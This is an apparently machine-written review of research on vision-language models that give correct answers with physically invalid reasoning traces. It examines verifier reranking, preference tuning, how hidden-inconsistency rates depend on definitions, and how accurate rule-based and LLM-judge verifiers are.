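# Reducing hidden inconsistency in model outputs: verifier reranking and preference tuning on reasoning traces

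## Correct answers with inconsistent traces

An AI model's output has a hidden inconsistency when the final answer is correct but the reasoning written with it could not be true. Tests that grade only answers count such outputs as successes. But people and programs also read the reasoning. A student may learn false physics from it, and a planning system may take a wrong direction or position from it. Researchers have tried two remedies: having a separate checker choose among several of the model's outputs, and training the model on pairs of outputs that differ in a single physical claim. In *World Models in Words*, the central study of the subject, Bourigault (2026) tested both remedies on questions about physical scenes. The study is a single-author preprint from the University of Oxford.

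Suppose a picture shows a 2 kg block on a frictionless table, with one rope pulling it to the right with 10 newtons and another pulling it to the left with 4. The question asks how large the acceleration is, and the options are 2, 3, 5 and 7 metres per second squared. A model writes that the net force is 6 newtons to the right and that the block therefore accelerates to the left at 3 metres per second squared, then picks 3. The answer is correct, but the reasoning is physically impossible because a body accelerates in the direction of the net force on it. The numbers are only an illustration, but Bourigault gives a rightward net force with a leftward acceleration as an example of an invalid physical prediction.

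The models are vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. Like other language models, they build a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. The same question can therefore yield different replies, and a model that reverses the block's direction on one run may get it right on the next.

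A trace is the written steps a model gives with its answer. A verifier is any procedure outside the model that judges a trace. It may be a fixed set of rules, a scorer trained on examples, or another language model prompted to give a verdict, usually called an LLM judge. Bourigault relies mainly on rules, which missed about a fifth of the errors human annotators marked.

In reranking, or best-of-n selection, the model answers a question several times, a verifier scores each trace, and the user sees only the output with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged. Preference training adjusts the model using pairs of outputs, making the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Here the worse output is a copy of a valid trace with one deliberate error, such as a reversed force. Bourigault reports gains from both methods, with the larger gains from preference training,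 which cut one model's rate of hidden inconsistency from 42% to 25%.

### The form of the trace

Free prose is hard for a program to check, so Bourigault asks the models for a structured record. Ordinary evaluation maps an image $I$ and a question $q$ to an answer $a$. The structured version asks for more:

$$(I, q) \mapsto (s_0, \Delta s, s_1, a)$$

Here $s_0$ is the initial physical state, $\Delta s$ the change, $s_1$ the resulting state and $a$ the answer. The model writes all of this as JSON, a text format with named fields, and adds a derivation of one to three sentences. The faulty block trace would fill the fields like this:

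| Part | What the model must fill in | The block |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Objects, relations, forces with direction and size, variables, assumptions | 2 kg block on a table; 10 N right, 4 N left; no friction |
| Change | Physical law, predicted effect, supporting evidence, optional equation | Newton's second law; the block accelerates left |
| Resulting state | What differs from the initial state, new values | Leftward speed grows; acceleration 3 m/s² |
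| Answer | Value, unit, one-sentence justification | 3 m/s² |

Because the fields are separate, a program can compare the direction of the net force with the direction of the acceleration, which would be much harder in prose. But the template also includes a field for a predicted effect, which can lead a model to state a direction that the question did not need. A model answering freely could give only the size of the acceleration. The template may therefore cause some of the errors it exposes.

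### Two ways to count

The hidden inconsistency rate (HIR) comes in two versions with the same numerator. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $\hat a_i$ the model's answer to question $i$, $a_i^{*}$ the correct answer and $\hat\tau_i$ the model's trace. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Over all answers, the rate is

$$\mathrm{HIR}_{\mathrm{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat a_i = a_i^{*} \wedge \neg\mathrm{Valid}(\hat\tau_i)\right]$$

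and over correct answers only it is

$$\mathrm{HIR}_{\mathrm{correct}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\hat a_i = a_i^{*} \wedge \neg\mathrm{Valid}(\hat\tau_i)\right]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\hat a_i = a_i^{*}\right]}$$

Suppose a model answers 20 questions, gets 12 right, and gives an invalid trace with 3 of those 12. The rate of correct answers with invalid traces is 3/20, or 15%, over all answers and 3/12, or 25%, over correct answers. Neither rate changes if 5 of the 8 wrong answers also have invalid traces, because both exclude outputs that an answer-only test would catch. The first rate always equals the second multiplied by accuracy (here 25% of 60%).

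Below, HIR means the rate over correct answers unless stated otherwise. This rate can fall even when no trace has improved. If the model in the example now gets one of the three questions with inconsistent traces wrong, HIR falls from 25% to 2/11, about 18%. A lower HIR is therefore an improvement only if accuracy has not dropped.

### Truth, agreement and cause

The literature uses "faithfulness" to mean that a trace describes the scene accurately, that it agrees with the answer, or that it caused the answer. Using one word for all three makes them easy to confuse.

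A trace can be false of the scene because the model misread the picture, e.g. by overlooking one of the two ropes, or because it read the picture correctly and then contradicted a law of physics, as with the block. Bourigault's verifier checks for misreadings by comparing the trace with stored facts about the diagram, and for impossible changes by applying physical rules. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) deals with the misreadings by examining visual faithfulness, which means that each step has a basis in the image. It finds that a model can answer correctly even when some of its steps lack that basis. A model can also describe the image correctly throughout and still reach a wrong answer through faulty reasoning.

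Agreement between trace and answer is a weaker requirement. The block trace meets it, since trace and answer both give 3 metres per second squared. If the question had asked for the direction and the model had picked "right" after writing "left", the two would have conflicted. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They planted a false statement at the start of a model's reasoning, and the model chose the correct option even though its reasoning contained the opposite claim. They use "faithfulness" to mean only that reasoning and answer match, and they explicitly separate this from the stronger claim that the reasoning reflects how the model decided.

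That stronger claim is about whether the trace caused the answer. A model might reach its answer through a familiar pattern in the question and produce the steps as a justification. Testing this requires changing the trace. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) alter the visual and textual parts of a model's reasoning and measure how much its prediction changes.

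Bourigault claims to measure only truth and agreement, and treats the trace as a public statement that others can audit, whatever went on inside the model. One side experiment in the preprint comes close to testing whether the trace causes the answer. Bourigault changes a single quantity in a correct trace, such as the direction of a force, and asks the model whether its answer changes. Across the closed models, the answer flipped in 84.1% of cases, so models evidently use the text they are given. But the edited traces were reference traces, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's own trace produced its original answer. A remedy that makes traces truer would not necessarily change how the model arrives at answers.

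### Seven models compared

Bourigault built 200 synthetic scenarios, each with a diagram, a question, a correct answer and a valid trace whose result a program can recompute. They cover 17 families of introductory physics, from inclined planes, collisions and pulleys to circuits, lenses and electromagnetic induction. Bourigault also converted 194 items to the same format from three existing collections, ScienceQA (school science), CLEVRER (videos of moving and colliding objects) and MathVista (mathematics with pictures).

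Seven models produced traces for these questions. The last column below is a calculation from the published figures, accuracy multiplied by HIR.

| Model | Correct answers | Trace agrees with answer | HIR over correct answers | HIR over all answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 91% | 18% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 88% | 24% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% | 31% | 20% |
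| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 82% | 33% | 20% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 80% | 34% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 78% | 35% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 72% | 42% | 18% |

Even the most accurate model gave an invalid trace with nearly one in five of its correct answers. This share, the HIR, rises steadily as accuracy falls. As a share of all answers, however, correct answers with invalid traces hardly increase, staying between 17% and 20% for every model except Claude Opus 4.7. A user would see such an answer about as often from GPT-5.5 as from the far weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but a correct answer from Qwen2.5-VL-7B is less likely to have a valid trace.

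These figures are less precise than Bourigault reports. The preprint lists a 95% confidence interval of no more than 2.5 percentage points either way for every value, but the four closed models (from Anthropic and OpenAI) each answered 194 examples per condition and the three open ones 244. For an accuracy of 76% on 194 examples, the standard binomial formula gives about 6 points either way, and a margin of 2.5 points would take more than 1,100 examples. The four models with an HIR between 31% and 35% are therefore indistinguishable, while the gap between 18% and 42% is too large to be due to chance. The closed and open models also did not answer the same set of questions, and the appendices conflict on whether the closed models' 194 examples included synthetic diagrams.

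The appendix on external data reveals a larger problem. On the synthetic diagrams, the four closed models together produce 79.1% correct answers but only 36.3% valid traces. Even if every valid trace accompanied a correct answer, the remaining 42.8 percentage points of correct answers would have invalid traces, so the HIR would be at least 54% (42.8/79.1). The main table lists the same four models at between 18% and 35%. The most likely reason is a difference in verifiers. The appendix figure comes from an ensemble that rejects a trace if either the rules or an LLM judge objects, whereas the main results appear to rest on the rules alone. Bourigault does not reconcile the two results. The range of 18% to 42% therefore reflects one verifier, and a stricter verifier in the same study gives a much higher rate.

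To locate the models' errors, Bourigault also gives each model the correct initial state and records the gain in accuracy, then adds the correct change and records the further gain. For GPT-4o, the correct state added 2 points and the correct change another 19. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gains were 16 and 30. Bourigault concludes that predicting the change is the main bottleneck for all but the two strongest models. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a correct change can include the governing equation, which gives the model most of what it needs to find the answer. The two strongest models gave unexpected results. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 9 points when given the correct state and 13 more when given the correct change. Bourigault suggests that the outside information disrupts checks these models have learned to make on their own readings, and advises caution in using the method on strong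 models.

Other work attributes more of the errors to perception. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) examines traces from newer open models, including the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Wrong perception accounts for 222 of the 457 passages its annotators tagged, and it appears in 42 of the 44 traces that ended in a wrong answer. Spatial questions depend more on perception than clean physics diagrams do, so both findings can be true.

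The seven models quickly became outdated. The open ones were already a generation behind when the preprint appeared in May 2026. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), from April, tests their successors, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), from September, uses Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. In the same month, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reported an expert audit of six leading physics benchmarks. After the reviewers corrected grading errors and repaired or dropped flawed questions, frontier models scored nearly perfectly. None of these works repeats Bourigault's measurement, so the current rate is unknown. The audit is also a reason to be careful with any high error count, since the questions or the grading may be at fault.

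### How the rate depends on the definition

Two other measurements from 2026, both on text-only problems, show how widely such rates vary. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave 150 mathematics problems to 14 models and scored the traces behind the 996 correct answers. An LLM judge marked each step as valid or invalid against a short human-written list of the assertions that any solution to the problem needs. The share of valid steps, scaled to 10, became the base score. The researchers then deducted up to 3 points for a trace much longer or shorter than the reference and up to 5 for an early first error. They call the 66 answers (6.63%) that scored 3 or less lucky guesses. This threshold is lenient, because a ten-step trace with one false step starts at 9 and still has 4 after the full deduction for an early error, so it counts as a lucky guess only if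 it also loses points for length. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human scores, at 0.64.

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports that 50% to 69% of correct answers had flawed traces. The study tested three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on school mathematics, science questions and questions that require several facts. Three LLM judges scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a trace counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. Short traces fail more easily under this rule, since one false step in four gives 0.75, while two false steps in ten give 0.8 and pass. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rate ranged from 44.3% to 83.8%. In Advani's opening example, an agent that has to find 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. The answer is correct because the agent makes two errors that cancel, using 0.2 instead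 of 0.15 and then writing 12 instead of 16.

Much of the gap between 6.63% and 69% may come from the models and the tasks. Yeadon and colleagues isolate the effect of the definition by applying two definitions to the same traces. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. Physicists labelled most of the traces, a debate between two language models labelled all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. The researchers then asked what role each error played. Eight errors were in lines of thought that the model dropped or repaired, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the requested result. In the other two traces, 1.3% of those with a correct answer, the argument for the answer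 failed. In one of these, the question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down" because an amplitude decreases, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

| Study | What counts as flawed | Who judges | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourigault | A trace that fails the verifier's physical checks | Mainly fixed rules | 18–42% |
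| Zheng and colleagues | Process score of 3 or less out of 10 | LLM judge with a human-written list of steps | 6.63% |
| Advani | Average step score below 0.8 | Three LLM judges | 50–69% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, any false step | At least one false claim anywhere | Physicists and LLM debate, then adjudication | 15.6% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, failed argument | The argument for the answer does not hold | The researchers' own coding of those errors | 1.3% |

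Severity labels are one way to make explicit which defects count as errors. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has language models rate each defect in a trace as neutral, minor, major or fatal. For its benchmark scores, it counts every defect rated above neutral as an error, though the labels would allow a higher threshold.

Bourigault's count uses one of the inclusive definitions, under which a single impossible claim can make a trace invalid even if the answer did not depend on it. An example is the block that accelerates the wrong way, because the question asks only for the size of the acceleration, which the false direction does not affect. A reader checking only whether the argument supports the answer could reasonably accept this trace, but the error matters if a planning system reads the direction from it.

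## What the verifier checks and what it misses

A trace counts as inconsistent only if the verifier rejects it, so any measured rate of hidden inconsistency includes the verifier's mistakes. Bourigault's verifier checks the trace's format, the initial state, the change, the answer, and whether the trace and answer agree. For each check, it returns valid, invalid or abstain. It can also label the kind of error, such as a wrong force or a wrong unit. By default the verdicts come from fixed rules, and an LLM judge can be added.

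### One trace through the rules

In the trace about the block, the forces are 10 newtons to the right and 4 to the left, but the acceleration is to the left. The verifier applies its rules in three stages, and a trace that fails the first doesn't reach the other two.

The first stage checks the format. The required fields must be present, every force must have a name, a target and a direction, and every spatial relation must come from a list of 14 types. The block trace passes this stage if the model filled in the template properly.

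The second stage checks the initial state in five ways. Every force must act on an object that the trace lists. Two objects can't stand in contradictory relations, such as one being both above and below the other. Numbers must fall within plausible ranges, so a temperature can't be below absolute zero and a speed can't exceed that of light. Gravity must point down, and the force a surface exerts on an object must not point into the surface. The trace must also match the correct values to within 1% where those are on file. The block trace passes all five checks because the model read the picture correctly.

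The third stage checks the change, which is where the block trace goes wrong. One rule looks for words that fit the type of problem, such as "Newton" or "force" for a block on a slope. Others look for signs that the model has swapped the states before and after the event, or for unbalanced brackets in an equation. The rule relevant to the block trace uses keywords to compare the direction of the force with the direction of the predicted effect. It counts "right", "upward", "increases" and "accelerates" as positive, and "left", "downward", "decreases" and "decelerates" as negative. If one direction is positive and the other negative, the trace fails.

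The rule works if the model writes that the net force points right and the block "moves left". But the trace says the block "accelerates left", which contains one word from each list, and Bourigault doesn't specify which one the rule should use. The rule also needs the direction of a net or applied force, but a trace that lists only the two ropes contains both directions. The rule can even reject a correct statement, such as that a leftward force increases the speed of a block already moving left, because it counts "left" as negative and "increases" as positive.

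The rule for agreement between trace and answer is looser still. An output fails only if its numeric answer is more than 100 times the value in the trace or less than a hundredth of it. In the block question, a model could derive 3, choose 7 and pass. Confusing metres with centimetres changes a value by a factor of exactly 100, so that error would pass too. In the dataset's documentation, Bourigault calls the rule verifier "shallow" and explains that it catches errors of structure, unit and sign but misses deeper errors of physics.

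The verifier abstains when a question leaves out something it needs, such as how much friction there is or how elastic a collision is. It abstained on 7.2% of traces in the human audit described below. Bourigault writes that abstentions are reported separately and never silently turned into failures. However, the formulas for state and transition accuracy count only "valid" verdicts as successes, so they effectively treat abstentions as failures. The formula for HIR doesn't make clear how abstentions are counted, and a shift of 7 points either way would be large relative to a rate of 18%.

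### Rules alone and rules with a judge

The judge is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. It receives the question and the trace, sometimes with the correct answer, and returns a list of errors and a confidence level. Low-confidence verdicts count as abstentions.

The ensemble rejects a trace if either the rules or the judge flags it, so it catches more invalid traces than either would alone but wrongly rejects more valid ones. Suppose each misses 20% of invalid traces and wrongly rejects 15% of valid ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they would miss 4% of the invalid traces (0.2 × 0.2) but reject about 28% of the valid ones (1 − 0.85 × 0.85).

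For the same 194 examples, the rules alone produced 120 failure labels on the four closed models' outputs, and the ensemble produced 813. Since the ensemble keeps every label from either source, 693 of the 813 came from the judge alone. Bourigault acknowledges that the ensemble is less precise and refers to the human audit for the size of the trade-off. But the audit table has only one set of figures, which doesn't separate the rules from the ensemble, so it is unclear how many of the 693 labels mark real errors.

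As the synthetic diagrams showed, HIR depends heavily on the verifier: it is at least 54% under the ensemble, against 18% to 35% in the main table. With a share $A$ of correct answers and a share $V$ of valid traces, the bound is

$$\mathrm{HIR}_{\mathrm{correct}} \geq \frac{A - V}{A}$$

The same calculation works for the ensemble's results on the three external collections:

| Source of questions | Correct answers | Valid traces (ensemble) | Lowest possible HIR (calculated) |
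|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic diagrams | 79.1% | 36.3% | 54% |
| ScienceQA | 88.6% | 25.8% | 71% |
| MathVista | 50.4% | 19.5% | 61% |
| CLEVRER | 19.2% | 24.6% | 0% |

The label counts make it doubtful that the main table rests on the rules alone. The table's published rates imply that about 133 of the four models' 776 answers were correct with an invalid trace, but the rules gave only 120 labels across all traces, including those with wrong answers. The table also implies that about 357 of the 776 traces lacked a valid transition. Labels are optional in the verifier's output, so some rejected traces may not have had one. If that doesn't explain the difference, the main table must come from a version of the verifier stricter than the rules and more lenient than the ensemble. Bourigault doesn't state which version it was.

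### The human audit and the stress test

To check the verifier, Bourigault had two people with a background in introductory physics label 400 traces. They saw the picture, the question, the correct answer and the trace, but not the verifier's verdict. They labelled separately and then discussed their disagreements, and Bourigault left out the cases they couldn't resolve. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the human labels are themselves somewhat uncertain.

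By these labels, 84% of the errors the verifier flagged were real (a precision of 0.84), and it found 78% of the errors the annotators marked (a recall of 0.78). Recall was highest for contradictions between trace and answer (0.89) and lowest for errors in units and scale (0.64).

The 0.89 figure is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes any numerical disagreement smaller than a hundredfold. Either the contradictions in the sample were very large or the audited verifier included the LLM judge.

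Bourigault's sampling method probably makes the verifier look more accurate than it is, too. The sample was stratified by the verifier's predicted label, with extra traces for rare labels. An error the verifier misses has no such label, so the sample favours errors it has already caught. Bourigault doesn't mention any reweighting to correct for this. Also, 50 of the 400 traces were reference traces known to be correct, included to test the annotators' attention. The verifier is probably less likely to flag these by mistake than a model's own valid traces.

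The figures are much lower in a separate stress test. Bourigault ran the rules on traces that a program had made invalid with a single change. For Claude Opus, the rules caught 45% of the perturbation types used in training and 17% of the held-out types. Bourigault's target was for the verifier to detect more than 60% of each kind of error. The gap between 45% and 17% is probably there because the rules cover more of the changes used in training. It can't come from overfitting in the usual sense, because the rules don't learn from training pairs. Bourigault reports that the ensemble closes much of the gap but gives no figure.

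### From precision to error rates

Precision doesn't show how often the verifier rejects a valid trace. For that we need the false-alarm rate, which depends on how many traces in the audit were invalid, and Bourigault doesn't publish this share. If we call it $\pi$, and write $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall, the false-alarm rate $f$ is

$$f = \frac{R\,\pi\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 100 of 200 traces are invalid. The verifier flags 78 of the invalid traces, a recall of 0.78. Since 84% of its flags are correct, it must also flag about 15 of the 100 valid traces, a false-alarm rate of about 0.15. It passes the other 107 traces, and 22 of them, about one in five, are invalid.

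These error rates can also be used to correct a measured HIR. The verifier's rate $m$ combines the invalid traces it catches with the valid ones it wrongly rejects, so $m = Rt + f(1-t)$, where $t$ is the true rate. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{m - f}{R - f}$$

The table below applies this to the lowest and highest rates Bourigault reports, under three assumptions about the audit sample. The 64% in the last row is the share of synthetic-diagram traces that the ensemble rejected. All the figures depend on the verifier making the same errors on every model, and on correct answers, as it did in the audit.

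| Share of audited traces that were invalid (assumed) | False-alarm rate | Claude Opus 4.7, measured at 18% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, measured at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.06 | 16% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 5% | 43% |
| 64% | 0.26 | below zero | 30% |

A rate below zero is impossible, so the assumptions in the last row can't all hold. The first two rows are both plausible, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 is about one in six correct answers in the first and one in twenty in the second. The finding that Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a much higher rate than Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable than either estimate.

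### LLM judges and correct answers

Most of the ensemble's labels came from the judge, so it matters how well language models spot bad reasoning behind a correct answer. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Human annotators found that 16.98% of a first collection of responses had a correct answer with a flawed derivation. In one illustration, a model asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 2 uses the formula for the circumference, $2\pi r$, and gets $4\pi$, which is also the correct area.

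The researchers then built a benchmark of 2,530 solutions labelled by 18 experts and tested more than 30 verifiers on it. Claude Sonnet 4, the model Bourigault uses as a judge, was right about the final answer in 88% of cases but about the whole solution in only 78%. Letting it reason at length first raised the second figure to 84%. The best verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 89% on whole solutions.

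These averages include many solutions where the answer and the derivation are both right or both wrong. For eight of the verifiers, Wang and colleagues give separate results for solutions with a correct answer but a flawed derivation. Four verifiers built for checking answers recognised between 5% and 12% of these as flawed, and the best of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B, recognised 46%. The benchmark is deliberately hard, as it contains only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B had contradicted itself over eight attempts, so that model's 46% is partly a result of the selection. The four specialised verifiers mainly compare the final answer with a reference, so they had little chance of detecting these flaws.

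Verifier quality also affected training in the same study. The researchers trained two models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing good answers. When the reward required a sound derivation as well as a correct answer, average accuracy over seven tests rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for the smaller model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the larger. However, the larger model's accuracy on one test fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. Verifiers that scored higher on the benchmark tended to produce better models, but the comparison covers only five verifiers.

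Newer models still miss flawed reasoning when the answer is correct. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and a grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. All nine solved the original problems at least 94.7% of the time, but GPT-5 noticed only 51.6% of the flaws, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, noticed 83.4%. Process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, failed in similar ways.

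Judges probably miss flaws because they solve the problem themselves, find that the answers match and then check the steps too leniently. One solution, for example, asserted that a collection must contain 20 trucks and cited invented principles in support. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation it didn't contain. Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who noticed 74.5% of the flaws on an easier set of problems. However, shuffled or missing steps are defects of presentation or completeness, so a judge that lets them pass might still detect a false physical claim.

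Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) come closer to that case in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by inserting false numbers. They audited CoT-Pass@k, a metric that credits a model for a problem if at least one of $k$ sampled solutions has both a correct answer and reasoning that an LLM judge approves. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four altered copies of each. The first copy had one wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. The second lacked the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the answer. In the third, only the final answer was wrong, and in the fourth, the same wrong answer replaced the right one throughout. Three judges assessed every version three times, and the majority decided. The metric prescribes R1-distill as the judge.

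| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the reasoning alone made no measurable difference to any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 heavily penalized a wrong final answer, but penalized it less when the reasoning contained the same wrong value. Careful checking would produce the opposite result, since a response with both errors has more wrong with it. R1-distill accepted most wrong final answers in both cases.

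The first result may exaggerate the problem for physical traces, for two reasons. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each altered number affected later steps, so some of the edits may be harmless slips. The solutions were also long, with a median of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, which makes one wrong number much harder to find than in Bourigault's traces, which had a limit of about 2,000 tokens. Neither reason explains why two of the judges preferred a wrong answer that was used consistently.

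Judges also tend to fill gaps in the reasoning. In one example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model concludes from two facts that a system is "controlled" but leaves out the rule that connects them. A formal logic checker rejects the step, while the LLM judges accept it, apparently because they supply the missing rule themselves. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) found the same leniency in three frontier judges, which gave high marks for completeness even when much of the reasoning was missing. The judges could often tell that a chain of reasoning contained an error but had trouble finding the faulty step. This matters for a verifier like Bourigault's, which is supposed to report what kind of error a trace contains.

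This evidence suggests that LLM judges are too lenient when the answer is correct. If Bourigault's judge errs, it appears to be too strict, since adding it multiplied the failure labels almost sevenfold. Its instructions may be part of the reason, because they require it to describe errors field by field, and a template with many fields gives it many chances to report one. Or the traces may really be as bad as the ensemble indicates. An audit of the judge's 693 extra labels would settle the question.

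### Testing a verifier on the wrong errors

A verifier can do well on one kind of error and badly on another. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that when LLM judges graded mathematics, their grades were much further from human grades for solutions by real students (a mean squared error of about 2.96) than for solutions by language models to the same problems (about 1.17). Bourigault's verifier judges only text from models, which seems to be the easier task. But a program made the perturbed copies in the stress test, so the rules' success on them is weak evidence of how the rules handle errors that models make.

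*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) measures what happens when the errors used to test a verifier differ from the real ones. Its first experiment resembles the problem of hidden inconsistency. An object sits under one of three cups, the cups move, and the verifier has to tell the object's true path from a false one. When the false path started under a visibly wrong cup, the models that passed the study's preliminary checks preferred the true path in 85% to 96% of comparisons. When the false path started and ended under the right cups and was wrong only in between, the rate fell to between 46% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

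Those verifiers had to answer immediately. In a related test on pairs of videos, when the frames showed each event clearly, three of four models did far better if they could write out their reasoning first. Written reasoning did not help significantly on natural videos, where a model has to find the event itself.

The second experiment compared eight possible verifiers: four models, each judging either directly or after written reasoning. For each of 400 natural videos, the researchers paired a true statement with either an easy or a harder false one. For example, if the true statement is that some jars are partly hidden when a phone first appears, an easy false statement would be that the phone never appears, and a harder one would be that the jars are fully visible at that moment.

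InternVL3.5-38B, judging directly, was the best at rejecting denials. It kept most of that ability without the video, so it evidently relied on the wording of the statements. On the harder statements, the verifier chosen for its success on denials was right 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a verifier chosen on the harder statements was right 63.0% of the time. The difference was 8.9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3), but it was smaller and not significant in one fixed split of the videos.

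The harder statements are also more realistic. Annotators examined 100 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model Bourigault trained, and found that 73 had a detail wrong and only 3 denied the event.

Weng and Huang then had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write five answers for each video and let a verifier pick one. The first answer was correct for 44.0% of the videos. InternVL3.5-38B, the direct verifier that looked best on denials, raised this to about 48%. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best direct verifier on the harder statements, raised it to about 53%. Choosing the verifier by its performance on denials therefore gave about half the improvement of choosing it by the harder statements. At least one of the five answers was correct for roughly 72% of the videos, so even Qwen3-VL-32B achieved only about a third of the improvement possible with a perfect verifier.

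## Choosing among sampled traces

For reranking, Bourigault has each model generate $k$ traces per question, where $k$ is 1, 4, 8 or 16. The trace that the verifier scores highest supplies both the reasoning and the answer. The method also works on closed models, but it requires generating $k$ times as much text and then checking it.

The choice only matters if the samples differ, and how much they differ depends on a setting called temperature. For each possible next token $i$, the model computes a number $z_i$. The temperature $T$ determines how these numbers become probabilities:

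$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Bourigault uses 0 for ordinary answers, where the provider allows it, and 0.7 for reranking. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has an 80% chance of writing that a block moves "right" and a 20% chance of writing "left". At 0.7, the probability of "left" drops to about 12%. About one trace in eight would have the block moving the wrong way, and the verifier would have to avoid selecting it.

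### The scoring rule

A trace earns 1 point for passing the format check. It earns 2 points each for a valid initial state, a valid change and an answer that agrees with the trace. Every abstention earns half a point, and every error label costs half a point. Three traces score as follows:

| Trace | Format | Initial state | Change | Answer agrees | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every check | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7.0 |
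| Has one detected error in the change | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Verifier abstains on initial state and change | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 |

The rule therefore ranks a trace with a known error above one that the verifier couldn't judge on two points. A trace with only one abstention scores 5.5 and ranks above the trace with the known error. The rule could reward overconfidence. If a question doesn't specify the friction, the verifier may reach a verdict on a trace with an invented value, but it abstains on one that leaves the friction unspecified.

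The rule gives no points for a correct answer, so a trace that describes a possible but wrong scene, and answers accordingly, can still score 7.0. Bourigault also doesn't explain how the procedure breaks ties, which must be common with so few possible scores.

A second version adds a score from the LLM judge. Bourigault calls this version a learned reranker, although it involves no training. The judge's score starts at 5 and loses 1 point for each error label, 1.5 for a faulty state or change, and 2 if the answer conflicts with the trace. An extra label from the judge therefore lowers the total by twice as much as one from the rules, so the judge can override the rules. If the rules pass a trace but the judge finds a faulty change and gives the trace two error labels, the total is 7.0 + 1.5 = 8.5. A trace whose change the rules reject and the judge accepts gets 4.5 + 5.0 = 9.5, so it is chosen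 instead.

In a third version, every trace with the most common answer gets a 10-point bonus. A trace can earn at most 7 points from the rules alone, so the most common answer almost always wins, and the verifier only chooses among the traces that reach it. Bourigault gives no separate results for this version.

### Why eight samples add so little

If each trace passes the verifier with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ passes is

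$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 30% of traces had a valid change. If samples were independent, at least one of eight would have a valid change for 94% of questions ($1 - 0.7^8$). But reranking eight samples with the rules raised the share of valid changes from 30% to 36%, and adding the judge raised it to 39%.

The gains in overall trace validity are similarly small for all seven models. The table also gives the gains from revision, where the model receives the verifier's objections and rewrites its trace once.

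| Model | Gain from one revision | Gain from reranking, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |
| GPT-4o | 4 points | 7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3 points | 6 points |
| InternVL3-78B | 3 points | 5 points |
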